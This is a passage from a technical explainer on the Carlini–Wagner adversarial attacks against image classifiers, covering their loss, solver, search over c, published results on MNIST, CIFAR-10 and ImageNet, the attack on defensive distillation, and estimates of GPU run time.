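Chen and colleagues ran the iterative L2 attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises distance and a margin loss together, on the same networks. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 ImageNet images with 9 wrong labels each. Carlini–Wagner used 9,000 gradient evaluations (9 values of c with 1,000 steps each), close to the 10,000 for the radius grid. The distances are means over successful attacks.

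| Dataset and target | Iterative L2: success, distance | Carlini–Wagner: success, distance | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 100%, 1.54 | 100%, 1.38 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, average | 100%, 2.41 | 100%, 1.97 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, hardest | 99.8%, 3.60 | 99.9%, 2.64 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 100%, 0.22 | 100%, 0.21 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 100%, 0.49 | 100%, 0.39 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 100%, 0.82 | 99.9%, 0.55 | 1.5 |
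| ImageNet, easiest | 100%, 0.95 | 100%, 0.51 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, average | 100%, 2.36 | 100%, 0.71 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, hardest | 96%, 4.06 | 100%, 0.97 | 4.2 |

The two attacks have nearly the same success rates. By contrast, a single L2 step reached an average target in 35% of attempts on MNIST, 43% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet, even with the radius chosen separately for each image.

The distances on ImageNet probably make the iterative method look worse than it is. Ten steps of ε/10 can cover the full radius only in a straight line, and with 1,000 labels the attack is likely to need several changes of direction. Even in L2 distance, it did worse than the L∞ version with the same number of steps, averaging 2.36 against 2.08 for average ImageNet targets. Chen and colleagues used nearly the whole budget to try many radii. A binary search at the same resolution would have left about 1,000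 steps for each radius. It is unclear how much of the gap this would close, but the table compares Carlini–Wagner with only one, inefficient way of running the iterative attack. The table also contains no run times, although all the experiments ran on a single Tesla K80.

### Run times on a GTX 1080 Ti

Bezirganyan and Sergoyan did measure time, on a GTX 1080 Ti. They attacked an undefended ResNet-18, which is a fairly small network. They used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source attack library, and left most settings at their defaults. The success rates below are for L2 at the best radius up to 0.5. They measured the times after switching to the L∞ norm, which should make little difference because the gradient evaluations are the same.

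| Attack | Reached the target | Any wrong label | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 39.1% | 61.6% | 0.7 s |
| PGD | 99.3% | 89.3% | 50 s |
| AutoPGD | 99.8% | 89.7% | 87 s |

An attack cannot reach a wrong target more often than it causes an error, so the correct label was probably among the ten targets. An attack that did nothing would then succeed 10% of the time, close to the 11% in L1. Without the attempts that targeted the correct label, the one-step rate drops to about 32%, assuming that the network kept that label in all of them, and the other two rates stay above 99%.

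The paper gives its times as the time for one adversarial example, but they probably describe a batch, so they can't reliably predict the time for one image. The reported 0.7 seconds is implausibly long for a single gradient evaluation on a 32 × 32 image. *AdvSecureNet* (2024) lists 0.82 minutes for ART's one-step attack on CIFAR-10. If that covered the 10,000 test images, each took about 5 milliseconds, and 0.7 seconds would be enough for about 140 images.

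The ratios are more useful, if all three times cover the same number of images. PGD took 71 times as long as one step, and AutoPGD took 1.7 times as long as PGD. AutoPGD needs only one forward and one backward pass per iteration, so the extra time more likely comes from the library's default settings or overhead than from the algorithm. AutoPGD's targeted success rate on this undefended network was half a percentage point higher than PGD's.

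## The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the minimum-norm problem that Szegedy and colleagues had tackled with L-BFGS. They still minimised a weighted sum of distance and loss, but they changed the loss, the solver and the way the attack keeps pixels in range. Their L2 attack looks for a list of numbers w, one per pixel value, that solves:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

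f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here f is the margin loss and κ (kappa) is a confidence setting, usually 0. In this formula c multiplies the loss, so a larger c makes success more likely. The attack searches for the smallest c that works.

### The margin loss

The inner maximum is the highest logit among all labels except the target. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the third label as target, the loss is 5 − 1 = 4. The loss reaches 0 when the target's logit equals the highest of the others. If κ is 0, the loss stays at 0 as the target's logit rises further. Its gradient is then zero, and only the distance term acts on the image, moving it back toward the original.

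When the loss is above its floor, its gradient is ∇Zⱼ − ∇Zₜ, where j is the non-target label with the highest logit. If a third label overtakes the original one, it becomes j, and the next step pushes its logit down relative to the target's. Because the formula contains no softmax, the gradient does not shrink when the network is almost certain of the original label.

A positive κ requires the target class's logit to exceed the next-highest logit by at least κ, which makes the target at least e^κ times as probable as the runner-up (about 7.4 times for κ = 2). This requires a larger perturbation, so κ should be 0 when the aim is to measure the smallest perturbation.

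Taking a maximum can make the solver zigzag, because each step lowers only the largest term and may raise another. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) analyses this for networks with a tropical layer, which uses an arithmetic where the maximum replaces addition. In one example, gradient descent works normally far from the minimum, but close to it one component of the gradient alternates between 2 and −2.2. The paper proposes a version of the attack for such networks.

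### Keeping pixel values in range

Carlini and Wagner considered three ways to keep every value between 0 and 1:

- Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips the image. This can work poorly with solvers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because clipping moves the image without the solver taking account of it.
- Clipped gradient descent leaves the variables free and clips inside the loss function. If a variable drifts to 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and small changes to the variable have no effect on the loss. The solver then has no gradient to tell it that a lower value would be better.
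- The change of variables writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1). The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid pixel. A w of 0 gives mid-grey (0.5), 1 gives 0.88 and 2 gives 0.98.

Carlini and Wagner adopted the change of variables, but it makes very dark and very bright pixels slow to change. A black pixel corresponds to w = −∞, so the attack code first shrinks the pixel range slightly, which puts black at about −7.6. To brighten that pixel to 0.1, the solver has to raise w to −1.1. This takes hundreds of steps at the usual learning rate of 0.01, and most pixels in an MNIST image are black.

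### Seven losses and three box treatments

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and three ways of handling the box constraint by running all 21 combinations on 1,000 random instances. Each attack tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, for a total of 200,000 gradient evaluations. The table below gives the MNIST results with the change of variables. Success was 100% unless the table shows another figure, and the means cover only successful attacks.

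| Loss | Easiest target | Average case | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| Highest other probability minus pₜ, floor at 0 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| The same, smoothed | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| 0.5 − pₜ, floor at 0 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of pₜ, second version | 1.97 | 3.58 | 6.42 |
| Margin loss | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
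| Margin loss, smoothed | 1.96 | 3.53 | 6.20 |

Only the three losses that use probabilities directly failed, and they failed most often on the hardest targets. Their gradients are tiny near the original image and large at the boundary, so no single value of c works for the whole path between them.

Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its larger perturbations may be partly due to the implementation. The second logarithmic loss is printed as −log(2pₜ − 2), which takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If the intended formula was −log(2pₜ), it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and has the same gradient, so the two losses should have given the same results. Perhaps the code clipped one of them at zero or computed it differently.

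The distances in this test also differ from the paper's main results. On MNIST, the finished attack's mean distances for the three kinds of target were 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60, but the same loss gives 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 here. These are closer to the squares of the main results (1.85, 3.10 and 6.76), so the table may contain squared distances, which the attack minimises. If so, cross-entropy's average perturbation was about 12% larger than the margin loss's, not 25%. The ranking of the losses that always succeeded would probably stay the same.

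The table supports the choice of loss more strongly than the choice of tanh, because how the box constraint was handled mattered less. With the margin loss, clipped gradient descent averaged 4.11 for an average target and 7.50 for the hardest. Projected gradient descent averaged 3.41 and 5.89, slightly better than the change of variables.

### The solver

The attack uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that sets a separate step length for each variable. For each one it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. With Adam's usual constants, the update is:

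m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η·m̂/√v̂

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and η is the learning rate. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all reached solutions of the same quality, but Adam converged much faster. Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, though they ran 10,000 steps for completeness.

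On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so every variable moves by η in the direction that lowers the loss, which is in effect a fast gradient sign step. With η = 0.01, a mid-grey pixel changes by 0.005, and an entirely mid-grey Inception image would move an L2 distance of 2.6. The attack's final perturbations on that network average 0.96 for an average target. The attack can therefore start with a perturbation that is much too long and spend many of the later steps shortening it and changing its direction.

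Adam suits a GPU much better than L-BFGS. The attack code adds up the objectives of all images in a batch, but each image has its own c and Adam keeps separate averages for each pixel value, so one image's progress doesn't affect another's step lengths. Adam also needs no line search. Its two averages take 2.1 MB for a 299 × 299 colour image in 32-bit arithmetic, a tenth of what L-BFGS needs to store ten pairs of vectors.

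### The full procedure

The pseudocode follows Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, with that program's default settings and pixel values rescaled to 0–1.

```
w₀ ← arctanh(1.999999 · (x − 0.5))
c ← 0.001,  low ← 0,  high ← none,  best ← none

repeat 9 times:
    w ← w₀,  reset Adam,  success ← false
    repeat 10,000 times:
        x′ ← ½(tanh(w) + 1)
        if Zₜ(x′) exceeds every other logit by κ:
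            success ← true
            if x′ is closer to x than best:  best ← x′
        w ← Adam step on ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)
    if success:  high ← c
    otherwise:   low ← c
    if high exists:  c ← (low + high) / 2
    otherwise:       c ← 10 · c

return best
```

Each inner-loop step takes one gradient evaluation, so the full run takes 90,000 for each image and target. The program checks for success after every step because the image tends to stay near the boundary and may be on the wrong side when the run ends. The program restarts from the original image for each new c, whereas Tabacof and Valle's version of L-BFGS starts from the previous perturbation.

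An optional early stop checks the loss ten times during each inner loop and ends the loop if the loss has not fallen by at least 0.01% since the last check. The test uses the total loss for the batch, so a few images that are still improving can keep the loop running for the whole batch.

Other libraries use the same name for somewhat different programs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) replaces Adam with gradient descent and a line search, and after a failure it doubles c instead of multiplying it by 10, as the original does. By default, Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner* tries 5 values of c, starting at 0.01, with up to 1,000 steps each. Papernot and colleagues mention fixing c as a way to save time. A paper that reports "a Carlini–Wagner attack" without its settings could have used anything from a few thousand gradient evaluations per image to 90,000.

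### A worked search for c

Suppose the strongest rival's logit is 2 higher than the target's, the logits are linear, and the gradient of the difference has length 4. Moving a distance s in the best direction reduces the gap to 2 − 4s, so the smallest successful perturbation is 0.5. With κ = 0, the attack minimises:

s² + c·max(2 − 4s, 0)

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2s − 4c, which is zero at s = 2c. If c is below 0.25, the minimum is at 2c, short of the boundary, and the attack fails. If c is 0.25 or more, the objective falls until the boundary and rises after it, so the minimum is at exactly 0.5.

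With a starting value of 0.01, the nine values are:

| Search step | c | Distance at the minimum | Target label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | No |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.2125 | 0.425 | No |
| 7 | 0.2688 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.2406 | 0.481 | No |
| 9 | 0.2547 | 0.5 | Yes |

The two logits tie at a distance of exactly 0.5, so the first recorded success lies slightly beyond it. The search has found this distance by the third step, and the last six steps only narrow down c. With cross-entropy, by contrast, the L-BFGS attack gives a different distance for each successful c.

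For a general gap G and gradient length L, the smallest distance is G/L and the threshold for c is 2G/L². A network with flatter logits therefore needs a larger c. Rony and colleagues observed this in networks trained on adversarial examples, which often needed a larger c than ordinary networks. The best c for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single value could suit them all.

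### Why c still matters on a real network

If the solver always found the true minimum, any c that worked would give the nearest adversarial image on a real network too. Suppose an image x* minimises the objective and has the target label. Its loss is zero, so its objective equals its squared distance from the original image. Any closer image with the target label would also have zero loss and therefore a lower objective, so x* would not be the minimum.

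Real solvers don't achieve this. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST and found that the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations, which they attribute to greedy early steps. In the linear example, the distance term pulls the image back with a strength of 1 at the boundary, and the loss pushes it forward with a strength of 4c. At c = 0.2547 the two are almost equal. At c = 100 the push is 400 times stronger than the pull, so the image moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

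In the linear example, that direction leads straight to the nearest boundary point, so following it greedily does no harm. On a real network the boundary curves, and the direction in which the loss initially falls fastest may lead to a distant part of it. After the image crosses, the distance term pulls it back and it can slide along the boundary, but it may stop at a local minimum. The learning rate adds to the problem, because a strong push also carries the image past the boundary and later steps have to bring it back.

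When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial example, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. We can infer little from this about other directions, which matter for whether a closer adversarial example exists.

Choosing the smallest successful c usually works well. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the one from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The best c was found with the same solver, so the true minimum perturbation could be smaller.

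### Restarts and rounding

The paper also describes a version that runs the solver from several starting points, to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum. This version picks the points at random from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. GPU time rises with the number of starts. The released program, however, always starts at the original image.

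The attack treats pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. In the last stage, Carlini and Wagner therefore round each pixel value to the nearest whole number. If rounding makes the attack fail, they use a greedy search to change one pixel value at a time until it works again. They report that this repair never failed, and their success rates include it.

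Rounding to whole grey levels can erase much of a perturbation on ImageNet. A perturbation of length 0.96 spread over 268,203 values has a root-mean-square change of only 0.47 grey levels, and rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. The released program returns the unrounded image, so testers who plan to save their results as ordinary image files should check the labels again after rounding.

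### The 2017 results

In the 2017 version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner report results for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. The L2 attack reached the target label every time. The table lists its mean perturbation sizes, with DeepFool's for comparison.

| Dataset | Easiest label, or untargeted | Average case | Hardest target | DeepFool, untargeted |
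|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

The attack's perturbations were smaller than DeepFool's by a factor of 1.6 on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they were smaller even when the attack had to produce a specific wrong label, in the average case, while DeepFool could produce any wrong label, which is easier.

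Perturbation lengths are hard to compare between datasets because the images differ in size. If the average-case perturbation were spread evenly over all pixel values, each value would change by 16 grey levels on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. The easiest-label mean for CIFAR-10 may include zeros, because the network was only 80% accurate and an image it already misclassifies needs no change. If so, the mean for the remaining images is about 0.21.

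The 100% success rate includes perturbations of any size. The search for c makes full success likely because it multiplies c by 10 after each failure until the attack succeeds. Starting from 0.001, the ninth value would be 100,000, which is large enough that the attack optimizes for the target label with almost no regard to distance. The attack could even alter an entirely black or white image so that the network classified it as any chosen MNIST digit.

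A success rate within a given distance would be more informative, but the published means aren't enough to calculate one. For example, the mean of 0.51 for the hardest CIFAR-10 targets could come from perturbations all close to 0.5 or from a mix of very small and very large ones.

Chen and colleagues' later measurements, with a tenth as many steps for each c, broadly support these results. The Carlini–Wagner attack is less prominent in recent benchmarks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, evaluated 30 defended networks with seven other minimum-norm attacks, each taking at most 500 steps per run.

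### The L∞ variant and the gradient sign methods

Carlini and Wagner built two further attacks that use the same loss. One minimises the number of changed pixels by running the L2 attack repeatedly and freezing the pixels that matter least. The other minimises the L∞ norm.

The L∞ norm is awkward for gradient descent because its gradient involves only the largest change. If two pixels have changes of 0.50 and 0.49, a step that lowers the first may leave the second on top, and the next step reverses the situation. The attack avoids this by penalising every change above a threshold τ:

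minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the solver gets every change below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and continues from the current image. It stops when the solver can no longer get every change below τ. If the attack fails at one value of c, it doubles c and tries again.

The fast gradient sign method and its iterated version also limit the largest change, so they are the natural comparison. The table gives mean L∞ distances, with success rates where they were below 100%.

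| Dataset and target | Carlini–Wagner L∞ | Fast gradient sign | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average | 0.16 | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | none (0%) | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 0.013 | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, average | 0.006 | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| ImageNet, hardest | 0.01 | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) |

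Carlini–Wagner's advantage over the iterative sign method in L∞ distance is small on the two ten-label datasets and larger on ImageNet, where the iterative method needed three times the change for the hardest targets. For the easiest CIFAR-10 label, the iterative method did better (0.0078 against 0.0092), an exception to the paper's claim that its attacks are never worse than earlier ones. A tester who cares only about L∞ distance on a ten-label problem gains little from the more elaborate attack.

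The paper also states that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value can produce any desired label on ImageNet. Flipping that bit changes the value by one grey level, which matches the mean for untargeted attacks, but the average target needed about 1.5 levels and the hardest about 2.5.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* includes an L∞ attack of the same name that solves a different problem. The user fixes a radius, and a tanh transformation keeps every change within it while the solver minimises only the margin loss. The attack's success rate therefore depends on the chosen radius and cannot be compared with the figures in the table.

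### Distilled networks

Defensive distillation defeated L-BFGS by making cross-entropy gradients round to zero. The margin loss avoids this because it is computed from the logits. If distillation at a temperature of 100 multiplies the logits by 100, the gap G and the gradient length L also grow by a factor of 100. The threshold 2G/L² then shrinks by the same factor, and the search for c can adjust to the smaller value.

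Carlini and Wagner reached the target label on every distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. These are the mean L2 perturbations:

| Network | Easiest target | Average case | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where the average perturbation grew by 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it grew by about 80%, to 0.60. Even so, this is less than three grey levels per value, so the distilled network is hardly robust.

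When Carlini and Wagner repeated an earlier experiment with their L2 attack, they found almost no correlation between temperature and mean distance (−0.05). The earlier tests, which used another attack, had suggested that robustness improved steadily with temperature, as success on MNIST fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

They also broke distillation without computing any gradients through the distilled network, by attacking an ordinary network with a high κ and reusing the resulting images against the distilled one. They first tested this transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of images that also fooled the second network rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at a κ of about 20. When the second network was distilled, reaching 100% required a κ of 40.

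## How the number of steps turns into GPU hours

The cost of a Carlini–Wagner evaluation is the product of five numbers:

GPU time = images × targets × values of c × steps × time per gradient evaluation

At 6 milliseconds per gradient evaluation, a full run of 90,000 evaluations takes 9 minutes for one image and one target. A thousand images would take just over 6 days, or two months with ten targets each.

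The tester chooses the first four numbers. The fifth depends on the network, the image size, the GPU and the number of images in a batch. The tester can measure it in a minute or two by timing a few hundred steps on a full batch.

### Full runs on a GTX 1080 Ti

Rony and colleagues published the figures needed for the formula. They ported the attack to PyTorch and ran the full version, with early stopping, on a single GTX 1080 Ti with 11 GB of memory. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset and counted any wrong label as a success. They ran MNIST and CIFAR-10 in one batch of 1,000 images each, and ImageNet, on Inception v3, in 20 batches of 50.

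| Dataset | Gradient evaluations per image | Total time | Time per image | Time per gradient evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 857 s | 0.86 s | 0.016 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 1,793 s | 1.8 s | 0.050 ms |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 127,756 s | 128 s | 6.0 ms |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. ImageNet needed the fewest gradient evaluations but took 35.5 hours, compared with 14 minutes for MNIST and 30 minutes for CIFAR-10. One evaluation on Inception v3 takes as much GPU time as 120 on the small CIFAR-10 network or nearly 380 on the MNIST network.

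The time per evaluation hardly depends on the attack. Rony and colleagues also timed two short Carlini–Wagner runs and three runs of their own faster attack on ImageNet. Dividing time by evaluations gives 5.9 to 6.0 milliseconds for all five runs, so Adam's averages and the tanh transformation add about 1% at most. Nearly all the time goes into passes through the network, so saving much time requires fewer or faster passes.

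### From 35 hours to 148 days

The 35.5 hours are for an untargeted attack. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Rony and colleagues followed Carlini and Wagner's protocol of 100 random wrong labels per image, for a total of 100,000 attacks. Running all of them with the full Carlini–Wagner attack, at 128 seconds per attack, would take about 148 days on the same card.

This extrapolation assumes that targeted attacks stop as early as untargeted ones, which may be optimistic because a chosen label is usually harder to reach. Rony and colleagues reused Carlini and Wagner's published results instead of running this test. They did run the full attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where nine wrong labels per image make 9,000 attacks. The same arithmetic gives 2.1 hours for MNIST and 4.5 hours for CIFAR-10.

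The number of targets matters more than any other choice in an ImageNet evaluation. These estimates are for 1,000 images at 6 milliseconds per evaluation:

| Labels attacked per image | Attacks | With early stopping as measured | With all 90,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 35.5 hours | 6.2 days |
| 100 random wrong labels | 100,000 | 148 days | 1.7 years |
| All 999 wrong labels | 999,000 | 4.0 years | 17 years |

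Estimating the average-target result takes only one random label per image, and so a hundredth of the full protocol's GPU time. Only the easiest-target and hardest-target results require many labels per image, and a tester who wants those can reduce the other factors. Chen and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, with 100 images, 9 labels per image and 9,000 steps per attack, takes 8.1 million gradient evaluations, or 13.5 hours at Rony and colleagues' rate. But using a tenth as many images makes the random error in a mean about three times as large, and the hardest of nine labels is usually easier to reach than the hardest of a hundred.

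### Batches and memory

A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, and processing a single image often doesn't use them all. Adding images to the batch adds little time per step until all the units are in use, which explains the large speed-up Carlini and Wagner got from running attacks in parallel. Beyond that point, doubling the batch roughly doubles the time per step, so the time per image stops falling.

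Memory limits the batch size. The GPU stores the network's weights only once, but it must store each layer's intermediate results for every image because the backward pass needs them. On a large network, these results take far more memory than what the attack itself stores. For example, Adam's averages for a batch of 50 Inception-sized images take only 107 MB, about 1% of an 11 GB card.

Splitting a batch is harmless in an attack because the images don't affect one another's steps, whereas in training they can. Twenty batches of 50 should give the same adversarial images as one batch of 1,000, apart from the effects of early stopping.

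For example, suppose a tester has a card with 8 GB, a common size for cheaper gaming cards. Rony and colleagues don't report how much memory their batches used, but if a batch of 50 images filled the 11 GB card, and the network's weights and software took 1 GB of that, each image took 0.2 GB. The 8 GB card would then hold 35 images at a time, so 1,000 images would need 29 batches instead of 20.

If 35 images are enough to use the card fully, each step takes 210 milliseconds instead of 300 and the total is still 35.5 hours. If they aren't, a step could take up to 300 milliseconds, and the total could rise to 51.5 hours. Both figures assume that the card calculates as fast as a GTX 1080 Ti. On a network of this size, having less memory increases the running time by at most half, and a slower processor could easily increase it more.

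A smaller batch can't help when the network and a single image no longer fit in memory on one GPU. *VIP* (2025), which attacks models that answer questions about pictures, used one Quadro RTX 8000 for most of its experiments but needed two for the model LLaVA.

### Why early stopping saves less in a batch

Early stopping cut the number of gradient evaluations from 90,000 to 54,007 on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. These totals are not round because the original program checks for progress every 1,000 steps, and a loop that ends early has always run one step past a multiple of 1,000.

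The CIFAR-10 count is 36,000 plus 9, which is consistent with all nine loops ending early after an average of 4,000 steps. The MNIST count is consistent with seven loops ending early and two running for all 10,000 steps. On ImageNet, 20 batches averaged 21,309 steps each, for a total of 426,180. That is 426,000 plus one for each of the 180 loops, which ended after about 2,370 steps on average.

Under this rule, no loop can end before its 1,001st step, so even an easy image needs 9,009 evaluations, or 54 seconds at the ImageNet rate. Checking more often would lower this minimum. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* sets the interval between checks to 5% of the steps by default, which is 50 steps in a loop of 1,000. With 5 values of c, its default run has at most 5,000 steps, one-eighteenth of the original's maximum.

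A batch also keeps running until its slowest image is done. Suppose that, at a given c, 98% of images could stop after 2,000 steps and the other 2% need all 10,000. Attacked one at a time, the images would average 2,160 steps. A batch of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one slow image, and if that image holds up the others, the average rises to about 7,100 steps. A batch of 1,000 would almost certainly run for all 10,000.

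The original program applies its 0.01% test to the batch's total loss, so it can stop before the slowest image has finished. If 50 images have equal losses and 49 have stopped improving, the last image's loss has to fall by 0.5% to keep the batch going. In a batch of 1,000, it would have to fall by 10%. A large batch can therefore waste steps on images that have finished and also cut off an image that was still improving. Batch size can affect both run time and perturbation size, but papers do not always report it.

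A better program would check each image separately and replace finished images with new ones. This is possible because the images don't interact, but it takes more bookkeeping than most implementations include.

### A notebook with a 12-hour limit

Hosted notebooks also limit session time. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for Colab, Google's notebook service, free sessions last at most 12 hours and end sooner if the user is idle. The type of GPU varies, and users are not guaranteed one.

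At the GTX 1080 Ti's speed, one batch of 50 ImageNet images takes 1 hour and 46 minutes. A 12-hour session fits six batches, or 300 images, so the untargeted test on 1,000 images would take four sessions. The 100,000 targeted attacks would take nearly 300 sessions, even with no time wasted. Google's Pro+ plan allows up to 24 hours of continuous running, enough for 13 batches, so the untargeted test would take two sessions.

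The original program returns its results only after the last value of c, and Google deletes the virtual machine at the end of a session, so a disconnection during the ninth value would lose almost two hours of work. Saving the best images and the current search limits after each value reduces the loss to about 12 minutes. Adam's averages don't need to be saved because the program restarts from the original image for each new c.

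Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, also provides free GPU notebooks. According to an undated NVIDIA article, the quota is 30 hours a week, slightly less than the untargeted test needs on one GPU. The targeted protocol would take more than two years at that rate.

Some notebooks come with two T4 cards. Sarı (2026), in *6 Free Cloud GPUs*, notes that each card has its own 16 GB of memory, so the pair does not act as one 32 GB device, and a model needs special software to run across both. This hardly matters for an attack on a network that fits on one card, because each card can hold its own copy and attack half of the images, which should nearly halve the time.

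All these figures depend on the speed of the assigned GPU. Colab can assign a different one from one day to the next, so it makes sense to time a batch at the start of each session.

### Is the margin loss slow, or the search?

In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the attack's unusual loss function explains how much GPU time it takes. They ran the same simple gradient update with each attack's loss, without a distance term or a search for c, and made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples per loss on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. Every run had 250 steps on a single Titan X.

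Two experiments compared four losses: the cross-entropy used by L-BFGS, the sign of its gradient used by the iterative sign method, the target's logit alone, and the margin loss. One experiment multiplied every gradient by 0.0005. The other rescaled each gradient so that the absolute changes in every step added up to 5, whichever loss was used. The table gives the average number of steps before the target label first appeared and the time for all 250 steps.

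| Loss | Equal multiplier: steps, time | Equal perturbation per step: steps, time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114, 4.25 s | 55, 5.6 s |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80, 4.05 s | 116, 5.6 s |
| Target logit alone | 134, 4.19 s | 80, 5.7 s |
| Margin loss | 126, 4.30 s | 95, 5.8 s |

Ozbulak and colleagues report that the margin loss took only 3% longer than the fastest loss. Calculated from the rounded times in the table, the difference is 3.6% with equal perturbations and 6% with equal multipliers, both still small. They conclude that the Carlini–Wagner attack is so slow because of its extensive search, not its loss.

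The conclusion is right, but the 3% alone doesn't prove it, because every run had 250 steps and so the comparison covers only the time per step. The margin loss also needed more steps than cross-entropy to reach the target. With equal perturbations it needed 95 steps, 73% more, and with equal multipliers it needed 11% more. But even a 73% increase is small compared with a search that can take 90,000 steps.

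The sign method was the quickest in the experiment with equal multipliers and the slowest in the one with equal perturbations. Taking the sign makes every component of the gradient 1 or −1, so the same multiplier produces a much bigger step. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that this larger step explains the method's reputation for speed.

Cross-entropy may have needed fewer steps than the margin loss because, when several non-target labels have similar probabilities, its gradient lowers all of them together, while the margin loss lowers only the most probable one. Cross-entropy also reached the target with the smallest total L2 perturbation in the equal-perturbation test. Carlini and Wagner got smaller perturbations from the margin loss, but they minimised distance and loss together for thousands of steps. Ozbulak and colleagues measured the perturbation when the attack first reached the target,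 and their attack did not minimise its size. The two results can both hold because a loss that reaches the target quickly can be worse at finding the nearest adversarial image.

### "No longer than a few minutes"

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, and about 10 times slower than the iterative sign method. They argue that run time matters because an attack might be too slow for an adversary to use or to run inside a training loop. They respond to the first concern by saying that none of their attacks takes longer than a few minutes on any one instance.

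Later measurements mostly support them for one image and one target. Rony and colleagues' ImageNet run averaged 128 seconds per image, but each batch took 1 hour and 46 minutes, and no result was available until its batch finished. Attacking one image alone would use the GPU less efficiently. If Ozbulak and colleagues' times are for single images, as they appear to be, a step with the margin loss took 17 milliseconds. At that rate, 21,309 steps would take 6 minutes and all 90,000 would take 26 minutes, which is practical for an attacker who needs only one image.

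Two minutes per attack is too slow for testing a whole model, because a hundred thousand attacks would take months. Attacking a full training set is also slow, even on the small network. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at 1.8 seconds each, one pass would take 25 hours and thirty passes would take a month.

Carlini and Wagner considered an unfair comparison of run times worse than none, and published figures vary enough to support their caution. The 55-hour Carlini–Wagner run on 500 CIFAR-10 images averaged nearly 400 seconds per image, about 220 times Rony and colleagues' figure for the same dataset. Differences in the network, settings, hardware and batch size could all contribute, but we can't tell from the two totals alone how much each one matters.

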